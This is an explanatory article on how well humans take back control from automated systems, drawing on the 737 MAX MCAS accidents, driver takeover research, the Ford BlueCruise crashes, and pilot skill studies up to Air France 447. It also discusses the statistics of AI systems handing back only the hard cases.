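In the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) created the dangerous state itself. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots normally set the stabiliser, or "trim" the aircraft, so that it flies steadily with no force on the control column. The column moves the elevator, a smaller surface hinged to the back of the stabiliser.

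A single faulty sensor could make MCAS trim the nose down repeatedly. EASA (2020), the European Union's aviation safety agency, warned that this could put the stabiliser in a position the elevator could not fully counter.

Soon after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, its left angle-of-attack sensor began to show about 75°, while the right one showed about 15°. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS ran for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units, where lower numbers mean more nose-down. The captain pulled on the column with about 90 pounds of force and trimmed up a little with the electric switches. MCAS started again. He trimmed up for longer, and the crew then used two cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor. MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser, but it was still at only 2.3 units.

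The switches removed the fault by disconnecting the automatic trim, but they also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, as the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains. The electric trim was the crew's quickest way to correct the fault's effects, and without it they had only a hand wheel. The first officer tried the wheel for a few seconds and reported that it was not working. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary of the official investigation, says that turning it would have taken too much force and too much time.

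The force needed to turn the wheel depended on the aircraft's speed, because the wheel has to move the stabiliser against air pressure, which rises with the square of the speed. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the speed had risen from 267 knots at the first MCAS activation to more than 340, which raised the pressure by at least 60%. For two and a half minutes the pilots held the nose up by pulling on the control column, often both together. They then apparently switched the electric trim back on, but used it only for two brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds later MCAS ran a fourth time. The aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

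Another crew had recovered from the same fault in October 2018, when MCAS repeatedly trimmed a Lion Air 737 MAX nose down. According to the NTSB, the pilots countered several of these inputs with the electric trim, then used the cutout switches and flew on to landing with the hand wheel. They had the same switches and wheel as the Ethiopian crew, but they had corrected the trim before cutting power to the electric trim. On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 MCAS inputs but not the last few, and the crash killed 189 people.

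Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew could have done. The official report called the activation of MCAS "unrecoverable". According to SKYbrary, the NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and criticised their use of electric trim and management of thrust. France's BEA made similar points. The Lion Air flight supports the view that the fault was survivable in principle. But the hand wheel became less useful with delay and increasing speed, so a procedure that was adequate after the first activation may not have been a minute later.

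Certification had assumed that pilots would act quickly. Boeing's safety assessment relied on FAA guidance that pilots take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the control column. According to the House Transportation Committee (2020), federal guidelines allowed four seconds for a response, but a Boeing test pilot took more than ten in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing nevertheless settled on a response time of four seconds or less, which helped put the failure in the less severe "major" category, and did not tell the FAA about the early simulator trials.

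A pilot who responds slowly to MCAS has a harder task and less time to do it. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser by just under 0.3 units per second. At that rate, a pilot who responds after four seconds faces a mistrim of about 1.1 units, and one who takes ten seconds faces the full 2.5.

Boeing's simulator tests also left out part of the real failure. The engineers moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the sensor fault that would cause this in service. The NTSB points out that the test pilots therefore did not experience the fault's other effects, such as warnings of conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, or the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall. On the accident flights the stick shaker started almost at take-off, so the pilots were already dealing with several alarms when MCAS first moved the stabiliser. A test of the fallback has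 to reproduce the whole situation at handback, including the original fault's effects on the instruments.

### States the fallback would not have reached

Skill at a task consists partly of avoiding the states where the task is hardest. A pilot who flies by hand after an engine failure feels the aircraft pull to one side and presses the rudder pedal within seconds. This pilot may be excellent at handling engine failures but have no experience of a 64° bank, because good early corrections prevent one.

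Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell formalised this idea in 2010 in work on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving by copying recordings of an expert. The recordings contain only the states that the expert reached. If the program makes a small mistake and drifts towards the kerb, it may reach a state that is missing from its training data. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the states it was trained on.

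Suppose a task has T steps, and the program errs with probability ε at each step while it remains on the expert's path. If it always recovered immediately, it would make about εT mistakes. In the worst case, it never returns to the path and every later step is also a mistake, so a first mistake at step t leads to T − t + 1 mistakes in all. Weighting each of these totals by ε and summing over t gives roughly εT²/2, which grows with the square of the task's length, as does Ross and Bagnell's bound.

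With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a task of 100 steps, the program that recovers makes 0.1 mistakes on average, while the one that does not recover makes about 4.9. Over 200 steps, the averages are 0.2 and about 19. Both programs would score 99.9% in a test on states from the expert's recordings.

A fallback takes over in situations that another system's decisions led to, and these can differ from the ones it usually faces. Suppose a driver copes with 99% of the situations that arise in their own driving, but always fails to control high-speed skids, which make up the other 1%. If skids make up 40% of the situations that an automated system hands back, the driver fails in at least 40% of handbacks, even though their skill hasn't changed. The 99% success rate is an average over the driver's own mix of situations, so it carries over only if the handbacks have a similar mix.

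The theorem concerns programs that copy an expert, and its worst case assumes that they never recover. People often do better because they can reason about unfamiliar situations. How much better depends on the task and the time they have. A programmer who inherits a half-finished code change can stop and read it, while the captain of China Airlines 006 had only seconds to respond.

The remedy in imitation learning carries over quite well to human fallbacks. A later method by Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell, called DAgger, lets the learning program act, records the states it gets into, and asks the expert what to do in each of them. The program then trains on those states too. The equivalent for a human fallback is to collect the states in which the AI system hands back control, or nearly does, and start simulator sessions from them. Designers can also keep the AI close to states that people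 know, for example by having a car leave the gaps and take the corners that a careful driver would. This makes handbacks look more familiar but reduces the AI's performance somewhat.

### Getting back only the hard cases

Many AI systems hand over separate cases rather than control of a moving machine. A program that processes insurance claims or reads medical scans might handle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. Each case may be returned in good condition, but the difficulty comes from how the system selects which cases to return.

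Suppose that out of every 100 cases, 80 are easy and 20 are hard, and that a person is right on 96% of the easy ones and 66% of the hard ones. Working alone, the person is right on 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 66% = 90% of all cases. If an AI system takes over the easy cases and hands back the hard ones, the person is right on 66% of the cases they receive.

The accuracy of the two together is:

(share kept × AI accuracy on kept cases) + (share returned × fallback accuracy on returned cases)

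If the AI is right on 98% of the cases it keeps, the AI and the person together are right on 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 66% = 91.6% of all cases. A planner who used the person's old average of 90%, instead of their 66% on handed-back cases, would expect 96.4%. The actual error rate, 8.4%, is more than twice the expected 3.6%.

In this example the person's ability has not changed. A manager who compares this year's 66% with last year's 90% might conclude that the staff had lost their skill or become careless. To check, the manager would have to compare accuracy on cases of the same difficulty.

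The staff's workload also falls by less than their number of cases. Suppose 80 of 100 cases are easy and take two minutes each, while the other 20 are hard and take ten. The easy cases take 160 minutes in total and the hard ones 200, so a system that handles only the easy cases removes 80% of the cases but only 44% of the work. An office that cut its staff by 80% would not keep up.

The size of the effect depends on whether people and the AI find the same cases hard. A program may return a form because of a coffee stain, even though a clerk can easily read the form. Accuracy on the returned cases would stay at 90% if they were no harder than average for the person, but fall to 81% if half of them were hard. So someone has to measure how well people do on the returned cases, not only how often the system returns them.

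That measurement can also improve the choice of which cases to hand back. In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. In learning to defer, designers train the system to also account for the person's likely accuracy, and to return a case only when the person is more likely than the system to be right.

The choice of which cases to hand back can make a large difference. Imagine an office with equal numbers of handwritten and disputed claims. The AI is right on 70% of the handwritten claims and 55% of the disputed ones, while the clerk is right on 95% and 50%. With a confidence threshold of 60%, the AI keeps the handwritten claims and returns the disputed ones, and the office is right on 60% of claims overall. The AI alone would be right on 62.5%, and the clerk alone on 72.5%. A system that has learned to defer correctly would return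 the handwritten claims and keep the disputed ones, and the office would be right on 75%.

Learning to defer needs good data on the person, though, and those data can go out of date. A clerk's accuracy, recorded when the clerk handled every kind of claim, may not hold once the clerk sees a different selection. The clerk may tire faster, or remember fewer ordinary claims to compare with an odd one. The system also has to learn about the people who will receive the cases, since a new employee and an expert may need different ones.

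Deliberately returning some easy cases makes the person's work more like the ordinary mix. In the earlier example, suppose the system sends the person 10 of the 80 easy cases along with the 20 hard ones. The person's workload rises from 200 minutes to 220, and the combined accuracy falls from 91.6% to 91.4% because the person is slightly worse than the AI on the extra 10. If the more normal mix makes the person even one percentage point better on the hard cases, that offsets the loss. The easy cases also let the office keep measuring how the person performs on ordinary work, which it could otherwise no longer do.

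## How well drivers take back control

Since about 2010, many researchers have tested how drivers handle situations that an automated car might hand back. Most of the experiments concern Level 3 automation, where the driver may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over. When the signal is urgent, most people respond within a few seconds. It is harder to tell whether they then drive well, and many experiments only time the response.

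### From the request to stable control

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h when it detects a crash blocking its lane seven seconds, or about 194 metres, ahead. The car beeps and displays a message. The driver, who has been playing a game on a tablet, looks at the road within about a second and touches the wheel after one and a half to two seconds. Meanwhile, the driver has to work out what the obstacle is, whether the next lane is free, and whether to brake or steer. The driver then makes the first deliberate input and carries out the manoeuvre, which lasts until the car is travelling steadily in a clear lane.

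Takeover time runs from the request to that first deliberate input. Researchers often count an input only if the wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%, which leaves out twitches and small corrections. The time budget is the time between the request and the point at which the automated system can no longer cope, which is seven seconds here. The takeover buffer is whatever remains of the budget after the first input:

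time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

A driver who responds after 2.7 seconds has 4.3 seconds, or about 119 metres, left before reaching the crash. A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² has to start braking within about 4.7 seconds to stop short of it.

Having their hands on the wheel is a poor sign that drivers are ready to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between takeover situations. Most of the variation in takeover time presumably comes from working out what to do.

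### How long drivers take

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies. The times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, the figure used for the human driver in the earlier braking example. Each time summarises a group, so individual drivers' times vary even more. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) make the same point about their own meta-analysis and add that collisions are outliers in the distribution of times.

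Much of this range comes from differences in the tasks experimenters set. In one study, participants had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry, and they took 19.8 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within studies, compared results between studies, and combined both in a statistical model. In all three analyses, drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when they had already practiced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration. They took longer when they had been holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

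Eriksson and Stanton's (2017) earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found that drivers took over more slowly when they had more time. With time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, average takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a review in which drivers without time pressure took a further 2.1 to 3.5 seconds. Designers therefore can't assume that a takeover time measured under one budget will hold under another.

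The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for safety. Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take far longer. In a study by Li and colleagues (2018), older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about 1 in 1,000 would need more than ten seconds. With the same average and standard deviation on a log-normal curve, a common right-skewed shape, about 1 in 80 would.

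### Quick responses and good ones

*“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports an influential early experiment with 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane freeway while the participants did a visual search task on a screen. The experimenters told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked for help. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved away and revealed a crash in their lane, five or seven seconds ahead, and the car immediately sounded a takeover request. Another group drove the same route manually, with no warning sound.

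After excluding some participants, the researchers analysed 28 drivers from the automated condition and 13 from the manual one.

| | 5 seconds' warning | 7 seconds' warning |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

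Drivers who had been using the automation produced two to three times the acceleration of those who had been driving all along. Acceleration here includes braking and sideways forces, so a high figure means an abrupt manoeuvre. With five seconds' warning, three of the drivers who had been using the automation stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The experimenters had kept the middle lane empty, but on a real road a car could have been in the blind spot.

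Drivers given five seconds' warning responded about a second sooner than those given seven, but Gold and colleagues judged that they generally drove worse. The evidence that they drove worse is weaker than the evidence for the effect of automation, because the difference in acceleration between the groups was not statistically significant and the groups had only 15 and 13 members.

A quick response can also be a good sign. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) gave 57 drivers a seven-second warning in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each driver took over nine times, across three traffic densities and three versions of a memory task. Drivers who responded sooner had more time left, and they generally braked and steered less sharply and felt more satisfied. A quick response may be good when the driver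 is alert and the scene is simple, but bad when the driver is rushing because time is short.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, by Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), analyses 466 takeovers from what appears to be the same experiment and suggests that speed and quality have separate causes. Drivers with better situation awareness, an understanding of what was around them and what would happen next, responded faster. The quality of the manoeuvre depended more on spare capacity, the driver's ability minus the demands of the situation, so a driver can understand the scene quickly and still find the manoeuvre too hard.

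Researchers have no agreed way to score how well a driver takes back control. In their review, Liang and colleagues list 38 indicators, from steering angle to heart rate. Any single indicator can mislead. For example, a popular one is the shortest time to collision during the manoeuvre, with a longer time counted as safer, but a driver can score well on it by slamming on the brakes, which endangers the car behind.

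Collisions are the clearest sign of failure, but they are too rare for small experiments to measure reliably. None of the 57 drivers in Delft crashed. Even if all of their roughly 500 takeovers were independent, a true crash rate of 0.6% per takeover would still produce no crashes about one time in 20. In a system that hands back control thousands of times a day, that rate would mean a dozen or more crashes daily.

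### Simulators and real roads

Almost all the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used simulators. For comparison, Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers and analysed by Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019). Average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the simulator studies.

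This doesn't mean that ordinary drivers do better on real roads. The manufacturers' figures presumably come mostly from test drivers, whose job is to watch the road, whereas many simulator studies distract their participants on purpose. Simulators also lack real danger, so people may feel less need to hurry.

Other differences probably make simulator results look too good. Participants know something is going to happen. In Delft, they received nine requests in one session, each 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, but the owner of a reliable car might go months without one. According to the 2026 review, Eriksson and Stanton found that seven seconds may not be enough for most drivers in real takeovers. Simulator experiments are therefore better for comparing conditions, such as driving with and without a tablet, than for showing how many seconds a driver will need on the road.

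### The ten-second rule in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what an automated lane-keeping system must do when it needs the driver to take over. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the newer one allows speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes, according to *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW.

The regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand. The car must keep driving during the demand and make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which stops the car with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand began before starting this manoeuvre, but it may start at once after a severe failure.

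The ten seconds are the minimum time the car must wait for the driver before it starts to stop on its own, and they don't guarantee that any obstacle is ten seconds away. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², the hardest braking it should normally aim for. Unless it slows down first, it must make the request at least 524 metres ahead, about 19 seconds before it would come to a stop. For an unplanned event, such as a load falling from a truck, it makes the request as soon as it detects the problem. If a collision is imminent, the car itself must brake or swerve.

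These rules make a normal handback easier than those in most experiments, where the driver alone had to avoid the crash. Ten seconds is also much longer than the average takeover times, and the car should stop if the driver needs longer. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, but much safer than continuing with nobody in control.

The rule helps drivers less when they respond quickly but badly. A driver who grabs the wheel and steers after two seconds will normally switch the system off and lose the remaining eight seconds of automated driving. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, most drivers acted well before the time ran out, often abruptly.

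The regulation also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available to take over. The car must detect at least two signs, such as blinking, a head movement or use of a control, within the last 30 seconds. These signs can show that a person is awake, but not that they understand the traffic. The check can also be slow. If a driver loses consciousness just after giving the required signs, the car may take 30 seconds to detect it, then warn for another 15 before issuing a transition demand. It then waits ten seconds, so 55 seconds can pass before it begins to stop.

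Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds to resume control, according to Liang, Calvert and van Lint's 2025 paper. Ford plans to offer its first "eyes-off" system in 2028, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency does an extra review of cars approved under Regulation 157. According to its *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, the agency checks for evidence that the car can follow British traffic rules and that the manufacturer has validated the system sufficiently in Britain. None of the listed checks covers how well drivers take over.

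### Fitting the time to the driver

Studies in Liang and colleagues' review recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The reviewers subtracted typical takeover times from the budgets recommended in ten studies and got an average buffer of 6.0 seconds. Without the one study that recommended 15 seconds, the average falls to 5.3. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was the longest or only one tested, so the average partly reflects which budgets the researchers chose to test.

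The reviewers propose a qualitative curve in which outcomes follow an upside-down U as drivers get more time to take over. Drivers overreact or crash when they have too little time. If they have far too much, they may take the request for a false alarm, and the handover becomes inefficient. The reviewers expect safety to stay high even then, with outcomes declining mainly because the driver's experience is worse. In one of the studies they cite, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. If a designer has to guess, it seems better to give too much time than too little.

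With an adaptive time budget, the car would predict how long a particular driver needs in a particular situation and add a buffer, instead of giving everyone the same time. The case for this is strong in principle, because a budget that suits an alert driver on an empty road may be too short for someone absorbed in a film in dense traffic. In the 2025 experiment, denser traffic made drivers brake harder, steer more sharply and feel less safe under the same seven-second budget.

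From that experiment, Liang and colleagues derived a rule for how much time the car should give a driver to take over. The car adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that prediction is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver expected to take two seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one expected to take five would get 10.3. Compared with the time drivers said they wanted, these budgets had an average error 13% smaller than a fixed seven seconds did.

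This is weak evidence that the rule would make takeovers safer, because nobody drove with an adaptive budget. The comparison uses stated preferences, apparently from the same drivers whose answers produced the rule.

The paper also reports that buffers of five to six seconds gave the best results, but its design can't show that the buffers caused them. Every driver had seven seconds to respond, so a buffer of five to six seconds means that the driver responded within one to two. Those drivers may have done better because they were more skilled or had an easier scene. The experiment doesn't show that a slow driver would do equally well with more time. It also couldn't test buffers longer than seven seconds, although the paper concludes that the benefits level off after five.

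An adaptive system would also need to predict takeover time before making the request. If it predicted two seconds and the driver took five, the 8.35-second budget would leave a buffer of only 3.35 seconds. Eye-tracking cameras could help, but Liang and colleagues rate visual attention as an "emerging" predictor in their review, and cameras can fail in poor light or when something blocks the view.

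The main limit is how early the car can detect a problem. At 120 km/h, it must do so 333 metres ahead to give the driver ten seconds. If its sensors reach only 200 metres, the driver gets six seconds, however long the car predicts they will need. The car could slow down whenever the driver seems likely to respond late, but it would then have to act on that prediction long before any request to take over. Liang and colleagues restrict their proposal mainly to situations that are not time-critical, which excludes sudden hazards such as another car cutting in.

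### Failures without a request

At Level 2, the driver supervises throughout and may get no request to take over. The United Nations states in its rules on driver assistance that there is "no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle". The driver therefore has to notice the danger as well as respond to it.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in which drivers did not take back control. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways.

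In San Antonio on 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was lit and straight enough to give the Ford driver a clear view for about 12 seconds. Neither he nor the Ford braked or steered. He had been looking at the navigation screen, and in the last five seconds he looked at the road for about one second in total. His final glance lasted 0.2 seconds.

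The car had warned the driver twice in the 30 seconds before impact, the second time with eight seconds left. Both warnings were for looking away from the road, not for the stopped car ahead. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because the system could mistake signs and bridges for vehicles and brake suddenly. Hands-free driving was available up to 80 mph. Ford told investigators that it also would not expect the emergency braking system to detect a stopped car with enough confidence to brake in such conditions.

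The driver had more time than most takeover experiments allow, but he received no signal to take over. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid the Honda moments earlier, which suggests that an attentive driver could have avoided it too. The NTSB said the probable cause was the driver's distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor.

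Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stationary cars at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing both of their drivers. The NTSB found that the Ford driver was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone. The monitoring camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. In both crashes, the driver meant to be the fallback was not watching the road properly, and the car's monitoring did not correct this.

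Even frequent glances at the road may not be enough. The NTSB cites laboratory experiments in which people watched very short clips of driving scenes. They could recognise a hazard from less than half a second of video when half of the clips contained one, but they missed 57% of the hazards when only 1% did. A driver using a reliable automated system is in the second situation, because they see few emergencies and stop expecting them. These results also give reason to doubt that simulator participants who are waiting for an emergency represent drivers on an ordinary trip.

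Ford's system counted drivers as distracted only after they looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, so a brief glance back restarted the timer. The NTSB recommended that Ford also detect repeated short distractions and distinguish attention to the road from attention to a phone. Better monitoring might keep more drivers ready, but it is hard to say how often they currently fail to take back control. Ford reported 35 crashes involving its Level 2 systems to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. Those reports leave out every time a driver noticed a hazard and avoided it, so a recovery rate can't be calculated from them.

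## How well pilots take back control

Airline pilots are probably the best-prepared human fallbacks in everyday use. Airlines regularly retrain and test them in simulators, a second pilot sits beside them, and an aircraft at cruising height often gives them minutes to act, while a driver gets seconds. They still sometimes fail when an autopilot hands back control. Some can't fly the aircraft accurately by hand, some fly accurately but lose track of where the aircraft is and what should happen next, and some misread what has gone wrong and competently carry out the wrong response. In experiments, hand-flying holds up fairly well after years of automation, but the abilities to keep track of the flight and diagnose problems hold up much less well.

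### Flying by hand

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew towards an unfamiliar airport with less and less help. The autopilot flew first, and then the pilots steered by hand with a flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show which way to steer. Finally, they flew using only the basic instruments.

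The researchers recorded an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or off the scale of the course indicator.

| Errors on arrival | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

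This is a good result, given that only two of the 16 said they ever practised without both aids. The differences in the table are not statistically significant, though a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

The one significant difference was in speed errors when pilots abandoned the landing and climbed away. They made these errors on 2 of 32 occasions with the flight director and 12 of 32 without it, according to the paper's table of results. These counts do not match a sentence in the paper's text, where the flight director condition is described as the worse one. With the flight director, the pilots also used the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically. On arrival, however, pilots made at least as many speed and altitude errors with these two aids as without them. Because of these arrival errors, Casner and colleagues suspect a problem with the autothrottle,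 or with pilots' understanding of it, when the autopilot is off.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline a harder test. They flew with one engine failed and no working autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They had to follow radio beams towards the runway in a crosswind, then abandon the landing and climb away. An examiner judged 78% of them good and 22% tolerable but notably weaker, although all had just passed their annual licence check.

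Recent practice predicted how well pilots did, but total flying hours did not. Pilots reported flying between zero and ten manual approaches in the previous month, and those who had flown more held a steadier speed on the approach (a correlation of −0.44, after allowing for total hours). This correlation means that recent practice accounts for about 19% of the variation in how steadily they held their speed.

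Ebbatson found that recent practice was linked to 12 of some 74 measures of performance. Chance alone would produce about four links, so a few of the weaker ones are probably flukes. The link with speed is too strong to dismiss as chance, but it doesn't prove that practice caused the steadier flying, because confident pilots may choose to fly by hand more often.

Two other simulator studies had similar results. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) found that practice and training affected how well 57 Airbus pilots flew an approach using basic instruments. In *Flying the Needles*, long-haul pilots followed the radio beams less accurately than other pilots, and recent practice again predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

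### Keeping track of the flight

In their second test, Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which stores the whole route and guides the aircraft from one waypoint to the next. The pilots had to navigate with charts and radio beacons on the ground, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised.

Only one of the 16 pilots avoided significant errors. Fifteen tuned the first beacon correctly, and fifteen flew to it without trouble. After that, four failed to start a descent that they had read aloud from the chart. Seven missed the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, three went below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading as they climbed away.

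The pilots clearly remembered how to work the equipment, but they had trouble checking the chart, judging where they were and working out what came next, which the computer normally does. This matches a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The trainees retained their handling of the controls well, but not their memory for procedures.

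Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer on, compared with 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots who stop following the computer's work lose the ability to do it themselves. But the same correlation would appear if some people concentrate less well with or without automation, which may be the case. Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using the computers, so the experiment measures their current ability but not how much they have lost.

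### Working out what has failed

The third test was diagnosis. Casner and colleagues made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that would have told the pilots so.

| Failure | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lags | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their altitude |
| One heading indicator is wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their heading |
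| All airspeed readings are wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was odd. In the airspeed failure, 15 of the 16 worked out the problem, but 15 also followed the false reading until the aircraft was close to a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. Half of the pilots set off the stall warning no more than twice, but the other half set it off between four and 13 times, so a correct diagnosis often came late or didn't lead to the right action.

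Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest. The researchers think this training may cover only a few familiar failures. The test was harder than real flying in one respect, because the co-pilot worked for the experimenters and had been told not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

### The effect of surprise

Pilots in training usually know which emergency they are about to practise, because the instructor tells them or they can guess, but they get no such hint in service. Casner, Geven and Williams studied the effect of this difference in 2013 with 18 Boeing 747 pilots, using events that included a stall, wind shear and an engine failure. Pilots took longer to respond to events they didn't expect, and struggled to apply procedures they had learned.

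Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that the 2013 experiment did not check whether the pilots were surprised. They distinguish surprise from startle, which is the body's reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang, and raises stress at once. Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive. It can occur without such a trigger, but the person has to find a new explanation before choosing what to do.

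In their own experiment, 20 airline pilots faced the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without, in varying order. The pilots had just practised eight recoveries from stalls and extreme attitudes, repeating the last one until they got it right. The stall began with a tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator quietly trimmed the nose up.

The experimenters told the pilot that the expected stall would come at a landmark. Before the surprise stall, they said this part of the session was about sensory illusions. They asked the pilot to climb and, as the stall began, to rate any motion sickness on a scale in the lower right of the cockpit. They then scored each recovery on four points from US guidance: disengaging the autothrottle first, starting by pushing the nose down, pushing firmly enough for long enough, and using the trim to help.

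Surprised pilots had significantly more difficulty following the procedure, even though they had practised it minutes before. This is good evidence because each pilot was compared with himself, so differences in skill between pilots can't explain the result. The surprise version also drew the pilots' eyes away from the instruments, so distraction must account for some of the effect. The scores measure how closely pilots followed the procedure, which is not quite the same as whether a real aircraft would have survived.

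A study published by EASA describes a worse possibility, in which pilots discard a well-learned skill and do the first thing that comes to mind.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The reading on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode in which the computers no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

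According to BEA, the French agency that investigated the accident, the aircraft was still flying almost normally at that moment. A gust had tipped it to the right, the turbulence was light, and the engines were giving a little less thrust than level flight needed. In BEA's simulation with no inputs from the pilot flying, the aircraft rolled gradually to one side over the next 49 seconds, but its pitch and altitude changed little. Small roll corrections and some added thrust would probably have been enough.

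The pilot flying pulled the nose up instead.

| Seconds after disconnection | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,000 ft, near normal cruising speed | Pilot flying takes over and raises the nose |
| 11 | Climbing, nose rising towards 11° | Other pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 | About 37,000 ft; left-hand speed display correct again, at 223 knots | Pilot flying has lowered the nose somewhat, at the other's urging |
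| 46 | About 37,500 ft; continuous stall warning begins | Pilot flying sets full thrust and raises the nose again |
| 97 | 35,000 ft, stalled, falling at 10,000 ft per minute | Captain returns |
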